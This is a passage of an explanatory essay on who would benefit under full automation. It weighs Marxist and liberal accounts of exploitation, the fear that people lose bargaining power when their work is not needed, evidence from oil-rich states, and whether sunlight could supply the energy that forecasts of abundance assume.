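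Marx also defined the rate of profit as S/(C + V), where C is the value of the machinery and materials that the work uses up. If C is worth six hours of labour a day, the owner's rate of profit is 8/(6 + 4), or 80%. The formula implies that businesses with many workers and few machines should be the most profitable, but they are not. Marx tried to resolve this problem in the third volume of *Capital*, and scholars still dispute whether he succeeded. Most economists have given up his underlying theory that labour is the source of all value, partly because it cannot explain why bare land has a price.

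The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the charge of exploitation does not need the labour theory of value. Whatever gives the food its value, the neighbour produced the food and the owner takes most of it.

The American economist John Roemer looked for exploitation in the distribution of property rather than in the workplace. He asked whether a group would be better off, and the rest of society worse off, if the group withdrew with an equal share of the assets. By this test, the neighbour is exploited. With five robots and half the land, he could produce seven baskets a day, three more than his wage. The owner, with the other half, could not reach her present eight even if she worked all day. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985), Roemer proposed that Marxists stop counting exchanges of labour and define exploitation as the result of an unjust distribution of productive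 assets.

The withdrawal test can count a group as exploited when it isn't. The philosopher Jon Elster imagined a puritan group that works hard only because it can look down on a lazy group nearby. If the two groups had equal assets and never traded, the lazy group might still gain by leaving and the puritans might lose, yet nobody would call the lazy group exploited. Roemer required that the exploiters also dominate the exploited, but he admitted he had no clear account of domination. He later added the condition that the exploiters would be worse off if they withdrew with everything they own. The valley's owner meets this condition, since without the neighbour she would have to work eight hours a day to keep her eight baskets.

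Alan Wertheimer, an American political philosopher, explained exploitation without a theory of classes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hiker lost in the desert meets someone selling a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker gains far more from the sale than the seller does, so an unequal division of the benefit cannot explain what is wrong. On Wertheimer's account, the seller takes unfair advantage by charging more than the water would fetch in a competitive market where neither side could take advantage of the other's special weakness. In the valley, several owners competing for the neighbour's work might pay him six baskets. The actual owner pays four because he has nowhere else to go, so her unfair advantage is two baskets. If a competitive wage were also four, Wertheimer would see no exploitation, although Marx's ratio would still be 200%.

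Equal ownership would therefore not end exploitation in Wertheimer's sense. If two citizens with identical shares in every robot met in the desert and only one had water, that person could still charge the other an unfair price for it.

Wright's definition of exploitation, in *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents* (2000), matters most for an automated economy. It has three conditions. The exploiters' welfare must depend on making the exploited worse off, they must do this by excluding the exploited from productive resources, and the exclusion must let them take the fruits of the exploited group's labour. If only the last condition fails, Wright called the relation "nonexploitative economic oppression".

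Wright compared European settlers in South Africa and North America. In South Africa they took the land and then lived off the labour of the people they had taken it from, first on farms and later in mines. In North America they took the land but generally did not use the labour of Native Americans. Settlers who needed workers had a reason to keep them alive, while settlers who wanted only land could, in Wright's account, adopt a strategy of genocide. The two cases differ in what would happen to the powerful group if the weaker one disappeared. The valley's owner would lose eight baskets a day without her neighbour, which gives him some power. He can slow down or refuse to work, and watching him takes up her time.

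### After the robots can do his job

Now the owner buys better robots, which run the farm without help and produce forty baskets a day. She dismisses the neighbour. She may then ignore him, or pay him four baskets to wait on her for twelve hours a day because she likes having a servant.

| Account of exploitation | She ignores him | She hires him as a servant |
|---|---|---|
| Marx, surplus labour | Not exploited, because he does no work for her | No surplus value in Marx's strict sense, because she sells nothing he makes |
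| Roemer, full withdrawal test | Not exploited, because she loses nothing by withdrawing with her own robots | Exploited, because by withdrawing she would lose a servant |
| Roemer, 1985 definition | Exploited, if her owning everything is unjust | Exploited, on the same condition |
| Wertheimer, unfair price | Not exploited, because they make no bargain | Probably not exploited, because a competitive wage might be even lower |
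| Wright, taking of labour | Oppressed but not exploited | Exploited, because she again takes his effort |

If she ignores the neighbour, exploitation has ended on every account except Roemer's 1985 definition, but his income has dropped from four baskets to none. Strictly speaking, the socialist slogan is wrong, because exploitation can end without any change in ownership. Cochran's fifth step can come true in the valley without doing the neighbour any good.

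Roemer's 1985 definition comes closest to describing what has happened to the neighbour. If he owned half of the new robots, he would have twenty baskets a day, but he has nothing. His loss from unequal ownership has risen from three baskets a day to twenty, even though the owner takes nothing from him. A critic could fairly object that, under this definition, "exploitation" just means unjust inequality.

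Marx's arithmetic handles this case worst. With no workers in the valley, no labour creates new value, so the surplus and the rate of profit are both zero, even though the owner has five times as much food as before. The moral claim behind the arithmetic, that people are entitled to what they produce, could even count against the neighbour. He could object on that basis when the owner took food he had grown, but once her robots grow all of it, he has produced nothing to which he could be entitled. A socialist who wants him to eat must appeal to a different principle, such as need or an equal claim to land and inherited knowledge.

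The British economist Joan Robinson anticipated his situation in 1962. Writing about workers in South-East Asia and the Caribbean whom capitalists had not yet hired, she said that the misery of exploitation by capitalists "is nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all". Full automation would put people who lose their jobs to machines in the same position.

### Service, debt and rent

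The neighbour could plausibly end up as a servant. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* explains that the economist David Ricardo took the threat of lasting technological unemployment more seriously than Marx did, and thought that capitalists might reabsorb displaced workers by spending their gains on menial servants or wars. Frase expects the rich in a rentist society to hire servants as a mark of status. The neighbour would have little bargaining power, because losing a servant would deprive the owner of a pleasure but none of the forty baskets.

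Wertheimer's standard is little help in this case. If machines can do everything useful, many people will compete for the few jobs in service, and the competitive wage may be so close to zero that four baskets would look generous. A market price is a reasonable measure of fairness when the market gives people a decent alternative, but full automation might take that alternative away. Philosophers such as Robert Goodin avoid the difficulty by holding that everyone has a duty to protect vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable. On that view, the owner wrongs her neighbour by ignoring him, whether or not she also gains from him.

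An income from the government would put him in a stronger position, though the owner could still profit from his dependence. Suppose he receives ten baskets a day from a public fund, and she owns the only land where anyone may build a hut. She can charge him six baskets a day for it, and more if his allowance rises, even though she no longer wants his labour. If he falls ill and borrows food from her, she can demand his future allowance as security and keep him in debt, much as Southern landowners did with sharecroppers.

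The sociologist Aage Sørensen would have counted her charge for the hut as exploitation, which he defined as income from any asset that earns more than a competitive return. Wright objected that, under this definition, workers on a high minimum wage would be exploiters. He counted rent as exploitation when a landlord takes the fruits of a tenant farmer's labour. The neighbour pays his rent from an allowance, so Wright's third condition fails again, but the owner would now lose six baskets a day if the neighbour disappeared. Exploitation in an automated economy would probably look more like this than like Marx's factory, with owners collecting from people's allowances the income they used to collect from those people's work.

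### The liberal reply

Liberals can accept nearly all of this and still reject common ownership. Suppose the government of the valley taxes away half of the owner's forty baskets and gives them to the neighbour. Each now has twenty, which is what each would have after withdrawing with an equal share of the robots, so on Roemer's test nobody is exploited. The government could also give the neighbour half the shares in the farm and let a manager run it for profit. The British economist James Meade made a similar case in 1964 for spreading private property widely. He feared that automation would shift income from wages to property, and he wanted most people to live partly on the returns from property.

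Liberals can add that public ownership has often failed to give the public much control. Soviet workers could not vote out the managers of their state-owned factories, and migrants in Qatar have no claim on the money from its state-owned gas. What a person receives depends on having an enforceable right to a share, which a tax law or a share certificate can provide.

Some libertarians object that taxation is itself exploitation, because the state forces workers to hand over part of what they make. This is awkward for Marxists because it closely resembles Marx's charge against employers. The objection is weaker in the automated valley, where a tax on the farm takes none of the owner's working time. She could still say that the robots are hers, but that claim depends on how she came to own the valley.

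The stronger socialist answer is that taxing an owner leaves her with power over others. An owner who pays half her output in tax still decides what the robots make, and she can threaten to move them elsewhere or fund a campaign to cut the rate. Her neighbour depends on every future parliament to renew his income. Shares give him a firmer claim, but only as long as he keeps them. If he sells his half of the farm for 200 baskets in a bad month, he gives up a permanent income for ten days' worth of food.

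Something like this happened in Russia, where from 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, or put them into funds that later collapsed, and within a few years managers and financiers controlled much of the country's industry. A later scheme that handed major companies to well-connected banks concentrated ownership further. Liberals conclude that a government should give people shares they cannot sell, as some proposals for universal basic capital would. That would protect the neighbour for as long as the rule lasted, but the owner would have strong reason to lobby against it, and the neighbour could no longer put pressure on her by refusing to work.

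## The case that people who are not needed lose their bargaining power

A third group of writers fears that most people will end up like the neighbour in the automated valley, who could no longer make the owner worse off by refusing to work, and that abundance alone will not protect them. These writers argue that rulers and owners have shared wealth partly because they needed ordinary people, and that machines could end that need.

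Work is the most familiar source of this power. After the Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people, labourers' wages rose steeply over the next century, even though Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold them down. But workers gain from being needed only if they are also free to refuse or leave. In much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of workers tied peasants to the land.

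People supply their rulers with other things too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose control of their institutions, lists tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A ruler who wants to use force against citizens needs soldiers who will obey. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

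Automation could weaken people's sources of bargaining power at different times. Software may take over office work while armies still need human soldiers, so clerks could lose the leverage of a strike long before soldiers can disobey orders without consequence to their rulers. The argument is strongest where machines supply production, revenue and armed force together.

### Why elites shared the vote

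In the nineteenth century, rich men who controlled parliaments gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explained this as a response to the threat of revolution. They argued that having the vote gave poor people reason to believe that wealth would be shared in the future.

An invented example shows how their model works. In a small country, ten rich people receive 64 coins a year each and ninety poor people receive 4, so total income is 1,000 coins. The poor could seize everything, but the fighting would destroy 55% of it and leave them with 5 coins a year each. That is better than 4, so they will revolt unless the rich offer them something.

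Taxes can't go above 30%, because the rich would then move their wealth into uses the government can't tax. If the government taxes everyone at 30% and shares the proceeds equally among all hundred people, each poor person has 5.8 coins, which is more than they would get by revolting. Each rich person has 47.8, a loss of 16.2 coins instead of the 64 they would lose in a revolt.

The rich would prefer to pay only when they are in danger. If the poor are organised enough to revolt in one year out of five, and the rich pay only in those years, the poor will average about 4.4 coins a year. They could get 5 by revolting now, so they have no reason to accept. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set the tax every year, including the years when they are not organised enough to revolt.

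The model also implies, oddly, that if the poor could threaten revolt in most years, the elite would not have to extend the vote, because the poor could trust them to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state.

British history fits the theory fairly well. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. A growing number of skilled workers also reduced inequality, so the wider vote was not the only cause. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that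 Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: the elite's values changed, rival factions within it wanted new supporters, or the middle class forced the change. They accept that all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If they are wrong, and elites shared power because their values had changed, people might keep that power even after they could no longer threaten revolution.

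### Adding machines to the model

In the model, a revolt always succeeds. If it could fail, and the rich lost nothing when it did, each rich person would have to choose between surely losing 16.2 coins a year and risking all 64. They would share only if a revolt had more than about a one-in-four chance of success.

Now machines take over all the work. Output rises tenfold, and the ten rich people, who own the machines, receive all of it, or 1,000 coins each. The other ninety earn nothing. Paying each of them the old 5.8 coins would cost each owner about 52 coins a year. But armed drones have cut the chance of a successful revolt to 1%, so a purely selfish owner will refuse to pay and accept an average loss of 10 coins a year instead.

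The usual reply is that providing for everyone will become very cheap. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, argues this in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He notes that some governments already spend half of national output. If output rose a hundredfold or more and governments kept redistributing the same share, he argues, even people with no wages would be far richer than today. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that 1% of world output might be enough to keep everyone in luxury.

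Suppose output in the example rises to a hundred times its original level, so that each owner receives 10,000 coins. The same payment to the ninety now costs each owner 52 coins, about half of 1% of that income. Even a selfish owner might pay, since refusing carries a 1% chance of losing the 10,000 coins, an expected loss of 100. But the owners could also buy more drones. If each spent another 10 coins and this cut the chance of a successful revolt to one in a thousand, refusing would cost an owner 20 coins in all, 10 for the drones and 10 in expected losses. That is still less than 52, so a selfish owner would have no reason to pay the ninety, even though the payment had become easily affordable.

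The ninety would do much better with votes than with charity. If they could still set a 30% tax when output had risen only tenfold, each would receive 30 coins a year, about five times what they had before automation. Each owner would lose 27% of his income, about the same share as before. But automation would change how easily the owners could overthrow the government that taxed them.

The first model ignores that danger because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) drops that assumption. Because democracies redistribute more, the rich have a motive to back a coup, and Acemoglu and Robinson expect very unequal societies to have the most trouble keeping democracy. Full automation would probably increase inequality before taxes, and it would reduce the number of people needed to carry out a coup.

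### The intelligence curse

The best-known name for this fear comes from *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). The title adapts the term "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up poorer or worse governed than others.

Laine had set out much of the case alone in 2024, starting from the observation that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX became far more successful. Talented people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care more about a mission than a salary. But anyone with enough computers could copy the best AI engineer. Money would then buy results directly, and people with ability but no money would lose their usual way of getting ahead.

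Laine worried that social positions would become fixed, with the people who were rich when the machines arrived keeping their advantage permanently. Laine did not predict mass hunger and thought governments might well pay everyone a basic income. This version of the argument is harder to answer by pointing to cheap goods, because a person can have plenty to eat and still have no means of changing anything.

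Later work is more pessimistic. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the leaders' hold on power by voting or by revolt. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have given employees free gourmet meals and done their laundry to keep rivals from hiring them away. Once AI does the work, the first reason disappears. Drago and Laine write that the effect could reach schools. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but that will not help teachers if the state no longer gains from paying for schools.

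They add that governments compete, so a country that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that lets them spend the money on more machines. They also cite research on the ancient world to show that weapons can have a similar effect on politics. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. Drones could reverse this if a few people could command an army of them.

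Retired people are hard for this theory to explain. Most no longer work, few could fight, and they cannot strike, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% in 1967 to 13% in 2000, and economists have credited the entire decline to higher Social Security benefits. Pensioners vote against politicians who try to cut those benefits. They have advantages that a jobless population would lack, because they spent decades paying into the system and workers expect to grow old themselves. Even so, their case shows that a group can keep a large share of national income for decades after its members stop being useful to employers.

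Shulman expects voters in general to behave as pensioners do now. He argues that if a typical person could earn $500,000 a year from wages but $100 million from a share of the income from land and natural resources, voters would demand the share. He says that in democracies "this would not be a close call." He also thinks governments could collect the money without much harm to the economy, because taxing natural resources does not reduce their quantity.

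This is the strongest reply, but it requires elections that can still remove a government. By Laine's figures, only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Drago and Laine note that global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

### Households that need nobody

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) takes the argument to its extreme in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describing a future in which the rich withdraw from society altogether. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad effects, and accepts that AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

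Carvalho compares that future with feudalism. A medieval lord was far richer than his peasants, but he needed them to work his fields, and he also needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith. Custom gave these people some claims on him. An owner with capable robots would need none of them. Carvalho concludes that such owners would have no material interest in other people's health or education and no incentive to support a basic income.

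He then explains how they might escape taxation. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars and uses the profit to buy food, clothes and the services of cooks and gardeners. The government can tax the profit, the wages and the purchases. If the family converted the factory to make robots, the robots could cook, clean and grow food and cotton on the family's own land. The family would then buy and sell nothing, so there would be no transactions to tax.

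Carvalho overstates a real problem. A government can tax the palace households' land and machines even if they sell nothing, as long as it can find these assets and its police can enforce the bill. A family that wanted to be fully self-sufficient would also need chips, metals and spare parts, which now come from thousands of specialised firms. Carvalho allows that the rich might trade these things among themselves, but the government could tax that trade too.

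People could also lose some of their bargaining power before machines are good enough to replace them. In 2023 the AI program AlphaCode 2 beat 85% of entrants in programming competitions. Carvalho imagines a student who reads this and decides not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the program might beat 95% of the next generation without having improved. Employers would then have more reason to use it, and students would have less reason to compete.

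Carvalho also expects AI to make protest harder. He cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helps suppress further unrest. He thinks endless made-to-order entertainment may also keep people quiet, though this is more speculative. In his view, cheap AI that anyone could run would give companies less power over governments, but it would not restore the need for workers.

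Owners of robot factories have a reason to want the rule of law, because their ownership depends on legal title. A ruler who can cancel everyone's pension can also seize a billionaire's factory, and a billionaire who understands this may prefer to pay tax under a dependable legal system. But property law can protect owners and give others nothing. American slaveholders had working courts and enforceable contracts, which protected their claim to own other people. Secure property law would help ordinary people most if they already held shares, homes or pension rights that the same courts had to enforce.

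### Does oil free governments from their people?

Nobody has observed a fully automated economy, so these writers look for evidence in rentier states, countries where the government gets much of its money without taxing people's work. The theory is that a ruler who can sell oil doesn't need productive citizens, and so has little reason to educate them or listen to them.

The comparison with rentier states is useful but easy to overstate. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for decades of free schooling and health care. The paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still have a reason to serve their citizens, does not depend on this mistake.

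The academic evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different claims. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the "political resource curse" can mean that oil makes countries less democratic, helps existing dictatorships last longer, or makes governments of any kind more stable. Hundreds of studies since 2001 have looked for such effects, and many found that oil wealth is associated with longer-lasting dictatorships, more corruption and, in poorer countries, more violent conflict.

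Oil may not have caused this pattern, because a country with a corrupt government may fail to develop other industries and then depend on oil even if it has little. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte that supports this explanation. They found that countries with more resources in the ground tended to have better institutions and faster growth, and argued that conflict and bad institutions lead to dependence on resources.

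Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a similar objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods, so lasting differences in history or culture could have produced the result. Haber and Menaldo used records going back to 1800 to test whether individual countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on resources, and found no evidence that they did.

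Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil has been a marked obstacle to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments there gained control of it in the 1970s. According to the paper, oil wealth began to hinder moves to democracy only after that change.

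The effect appeared when rulers got the money themselves, and this timing supports the bargaining-power argument but also limits the analogy. If AI companies keep most of the income and governments struggle to tax them, the companies will no longer need the public, while governments may need public support to stand up to them.

The evidence that oil money helps dictators stay in power is fairly good, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

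### Norway, Congo, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Drago and Laine suggest that people will be able to tell when the intelligence curse is starting by looking at where governments get their money. In 2022 the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

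Their own figures show that this is a poor test. Norway and Congo depend on resources about equally, yet Norway ranks second on the United Nations' Human Development Index, while nearly three-quarters of Congo's population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway has saved its oil income in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Alaska also has an oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend.

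Norway and Alaska both had working institutions before they had much oil money. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, notes that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and an active press. Alaska had been an American state for nine years when drillers struck its largest oil field, so it already had elections, backed by federal courts. Norway's government also still needs its people, since most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil. Its success shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but is not evidence that one could survive if nobody's work were worth taxing.

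The best evidence about dictatorships is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same ruler since that decade. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

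Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970, during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and spent heavily on public services to win people over. The rulers of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable threat. This pattern fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, except that the sultan shared money without giving up power.

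For people under such rulers, this is the most worrying finding in the oil literature, because automated weapons and surveillance would weaken the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept that revolt has produced welfare states in the Gulf but give three reasons not to rely on it. Rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people, they could return to repression once the danger passed, and AI would help them find and defeat rebels. Full automation would also remove two constraints on oil rulers, who need soldiers and engineers and must plan for the day the oil runs out.

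### Dictatorships, robot police and the right to leave

Shulman is much less hopeful about dictatorships than about democracies. A dictator who no longer needs citizens to serve in the army or police or to pay taxes can take their property and cut their standard of living. He can also torture and kill them with less risk to himself. How he treats them would depend mostly on his own intentions and partly on pressure from abroad.

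Democracies could move towards the same danger if they automated their armies carelessly. Plotters now have to recruit officers, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot, as the Moscow plotters discovered. A president with sole command of a robot army would need almost nobody's help. But Shulman points out that the builders of robot police can choose whether the machines obey one person, a parliament or a wider electorate. The choice may be very hard to change later. Machines that refused unlawful orders might protect voters better than human soldiers do, if legislators insisted on them before the human soldiers were replaced.

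People who live under a bad government could also leave. Shulman thinks even cruel rulers might allow this, since they would lose little by it. The Berlin Wall is some evidence for his view. East Germany built it in 1961 after more than two million people had left, many of them young, skilled workers the economy needed. A ruler with robots would have no such reason to keep people in. The emigrants would still need somewhere to go. Many countries now admit foreigners largely because employers want their work. Under full automation, the only remaining reasons to admit them would be kindness, family ties and treaties already in force.

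## How much energy sunlight could supply per person

Cochran, Marx's followers and the writers who fear that people will lose bargaining power all tend to assume that the machines will have plenty of energy. This assumption can be tested with physics more directly than claims about rulers or owners can.

A watt is a rate of energy use of one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, the world's energy supply in 2025 was just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Dividing that by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives 19 trillion watts, or about 2,300 per person. The average American uses about 8,600 watts, the average Indian 850 and the average person in eastern Africa about 140. These figures leave out fuel that nobody buys or sells, such as firewood that families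 gather themselves.

### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev studied whether people could detect radio signals from other civilisations. A stronger signal takes more power, so he sorted civilisations into three types by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. He calculated that if energy use on Earth grew by 1% a year, people would reach Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800.

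Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) quotes Kardashev's definition of a Type I civilisation as one with a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth". By that standard, the world was roughly at Type I in 1964 and now uses almost five times as much energy. Many later writers use a much more demanding definition, a civilisation that uses all the energy of its planet.

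The more ambitious version comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1973 he proposed decimal steps between the types and put Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, 2,500 times Kardashev's figure. Sagan didn't write down an equation, but later writers derived one from his examples:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power in watts, and log₁₀ P is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give P. For 1.9 × 10¹³ watts it is 13.28, so K is 7.28 divided by 10, or about 0.73. Each extra 0.1 on the scale means ten times as much power, so to reach 1.0, people would have to use about 525 times as much energy as they do now. At the past decade's growth rate of 1.4% a year, that would take about 450 years.

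| | Watts | K | Watts per person, at today's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use in 1964 (Kardashev's Type I) | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 | 490 |
| World energy use in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 2,300 |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 1.2 million |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 21 million |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.46 | 46 billion |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 46 million billion |

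### Shulman's million watts

Shulman expects voters in democracies to claim a share of automated wealth. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he also estimated how much energy there would be to share.

Shulman starts with the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and each square metre receives 1,361 watts. The total is 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, which he rounds up to 2 × 10¹⁷. He then supposes that people capture 5 to 10% of it, or 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ watts. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is 1.2 to 2.4 million watts each. Without the rounding, the lower figure is about 1.05 million, so "a million watts per person" still holds.

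If engineers could build computers as efficient as the brain and robots as efficient as the body, a million watts would run either 50,000 of the computers, at 20 watts each, or 10,000 of the robots, at 100 watts each. A person could also divide the power between the two.

Shulman defends these assumptions by pointing out that brains and bodies exist, so machines this efficient must be physically possible. Current chips are far less efficient. He estimates that Nvidia's H100 chip has close to the computing power of a human brain, though less memory. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so a million watts would run about 1,400 of them, before allowing for cooling. That would still be a great deal of help for one person.

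### What 50,000 brains would be worth

Shulman also estimates the value of this labour. A machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, which millions of skilled Americans earn, its work would be worth $876,000 a year. Fifty thousand such machines for each person on Earth would do about $44 billion of work a year per person. Shulman rounds the annual figure for one machine up to nearly a million dollars and gets "more than $50 billion". The total would also exceed $50 billion without that rounding if each person had 1.2 million watts, enough to run about 61,000 machines.

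The arithmetic is correct, but pricing the work at $100 an hour is misleading. At that price, the total for everyone alive would be about three million times the world's current annual output. Skilled work costs $100 an hour today because it is scarce, and employers buy only the hours that are worth at least that much to them.

Suppose a household buys 10 hours of expert advice a year at $100 an hour, and the value of an extra hour halves each time the number of hours doubles. A 20-watt computer costs a fifth of a cent an hour to run when electricity is 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the household could get advice at that price, it would buy about 500,000 hours a year, enough to keep 57 machines busy. Those hours would cost $50 million at today's wages, but they would be worth only about $11,000 more to the household than the 10 hours it buys now. If it had 50,000 machines, it would leave the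 other 49,943 switched off, because their work would be worth less than the electricity.

Shulman also points out that computers now do billions of times as much arithmetic as the people who once did sums for a living, but nobody earns billions of times their wages from it. Each extra calculation became worth less because other things did not grow with it. He thinks full automation would be different because robots, factories and researchers would all increase together. He notes that Japan, with many times Singapore's population, has a much larger economy despite having few natural resources per person.

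That is a fair reply about total output, and the household example leaves out work such as medical research, where one discovery could help everyone. But a household's time and the land near a popular city would not grow in proportion to the number of machines. The $50 billion is best understood as a measure of how much work the machines could do, and it is a poor guide to how rich anyone would feel.

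### A fifth of one percent of the land

Cochran claims that everyone could live as Americans do, which would take much less energy. Cochran wrote that the world used about 13 trillion watts, and that solar cells covering less than a fifth of one percent of the land could supply it. A fifth of one percent is about 300,000 square kilometres, so each square metre would have to yield about 44 watts, averaged over day and night.

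Real solar farms yield much less. *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) used satellite images to trace the outlines of 736 American solar plants, 92% of the large ones built from 2007 to 2019. The median plant with fixed panels produced 1.10 gigawatt-hours per hectare a year, or 12.6 watts per square metre. The median plant with panels that turn to follow the Sun produced 0.97 gigawatt-hours, or 11.1 watts per square metre.

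Most of the gap comes from the space between the panels. Developers set the rows apart to keep them from shading one another, so the panels cover only 25 to 50% of the ground. Cochran counted only the cells, and his 44 watts is reasonable for cells in a sunny desert. But the lower figures are the right ones for working out how much land a solar farm takes.

At those yields, today's 19 trillion watts would take 1.5 to 1.7 million square kilometres, or 1.0 to 1.2% of the world's land. That is five or six times Cochran's share. The total is higher if it includes access roads, fences and buffer zones. A study of 719 plants in the western United States, described by pv magazine (2025), included them and found 24.7 watts of capacity per square metre. Capacity is what a plant produces in full sun, and American plants average about a quarter of it over the year, so the yield was about 6 watts per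 square metre, which would raise the share to about 2% of the land.

But solar panels would not have to replace all 19 trillion watts. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, mostly from engines and power stations, according to a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car. If electric machines halved the amount needed, solar farms could supply the world from 0.5 to 1% of its land. To supply that alone, Saudi Arabia's Empty Quarter, which covers about 650,000 square kilometres, would have to yield about 15 watts per square metre. It is sunnier than most American sites, so Cochran's joke about depending on the Saudis is close to feasible, if solar farms covered the whole desert.

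Giving everyone the energy that Americans use now would take about 70 trillion watts, or 35 trillion if electric machines again halved the need. Solar farms would then cover about 2% of the world's land, or 4% with roads and fences. Crops and pasture already take up about a third. Cochran understated the area, but he was right that lack of land would not stop everyone from living as Americans do. The *Global 10m Resolution PV Power Plant Dataset (2019-2025)* from SIAT, a research institute in Shenzhen, shows that the world's large solar plants covered 8,432 square kilometres in 2019 and 16,289 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about a hundredth of the area that would match today's energy supply.

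Shulman's lower estimate, a million watts per person, comes to 10¹⁶ watts in total. At 12 watts per square metre, that would take about 830 million square kilometres of solar farms, and Earth's whole surface, oceans included, is only 510 million. Shulman does specify very efficient panels. The sunlight that gets through the atmosphere averages about 185 watts per square metre, so panels that converted 40% of it and had no gaps between them would yield about 74. They would still have to cover an area equal to nine-tenths of the world's land. Shulman points out that most of Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, but putting the panels at sea would take more than a third of the ocean.

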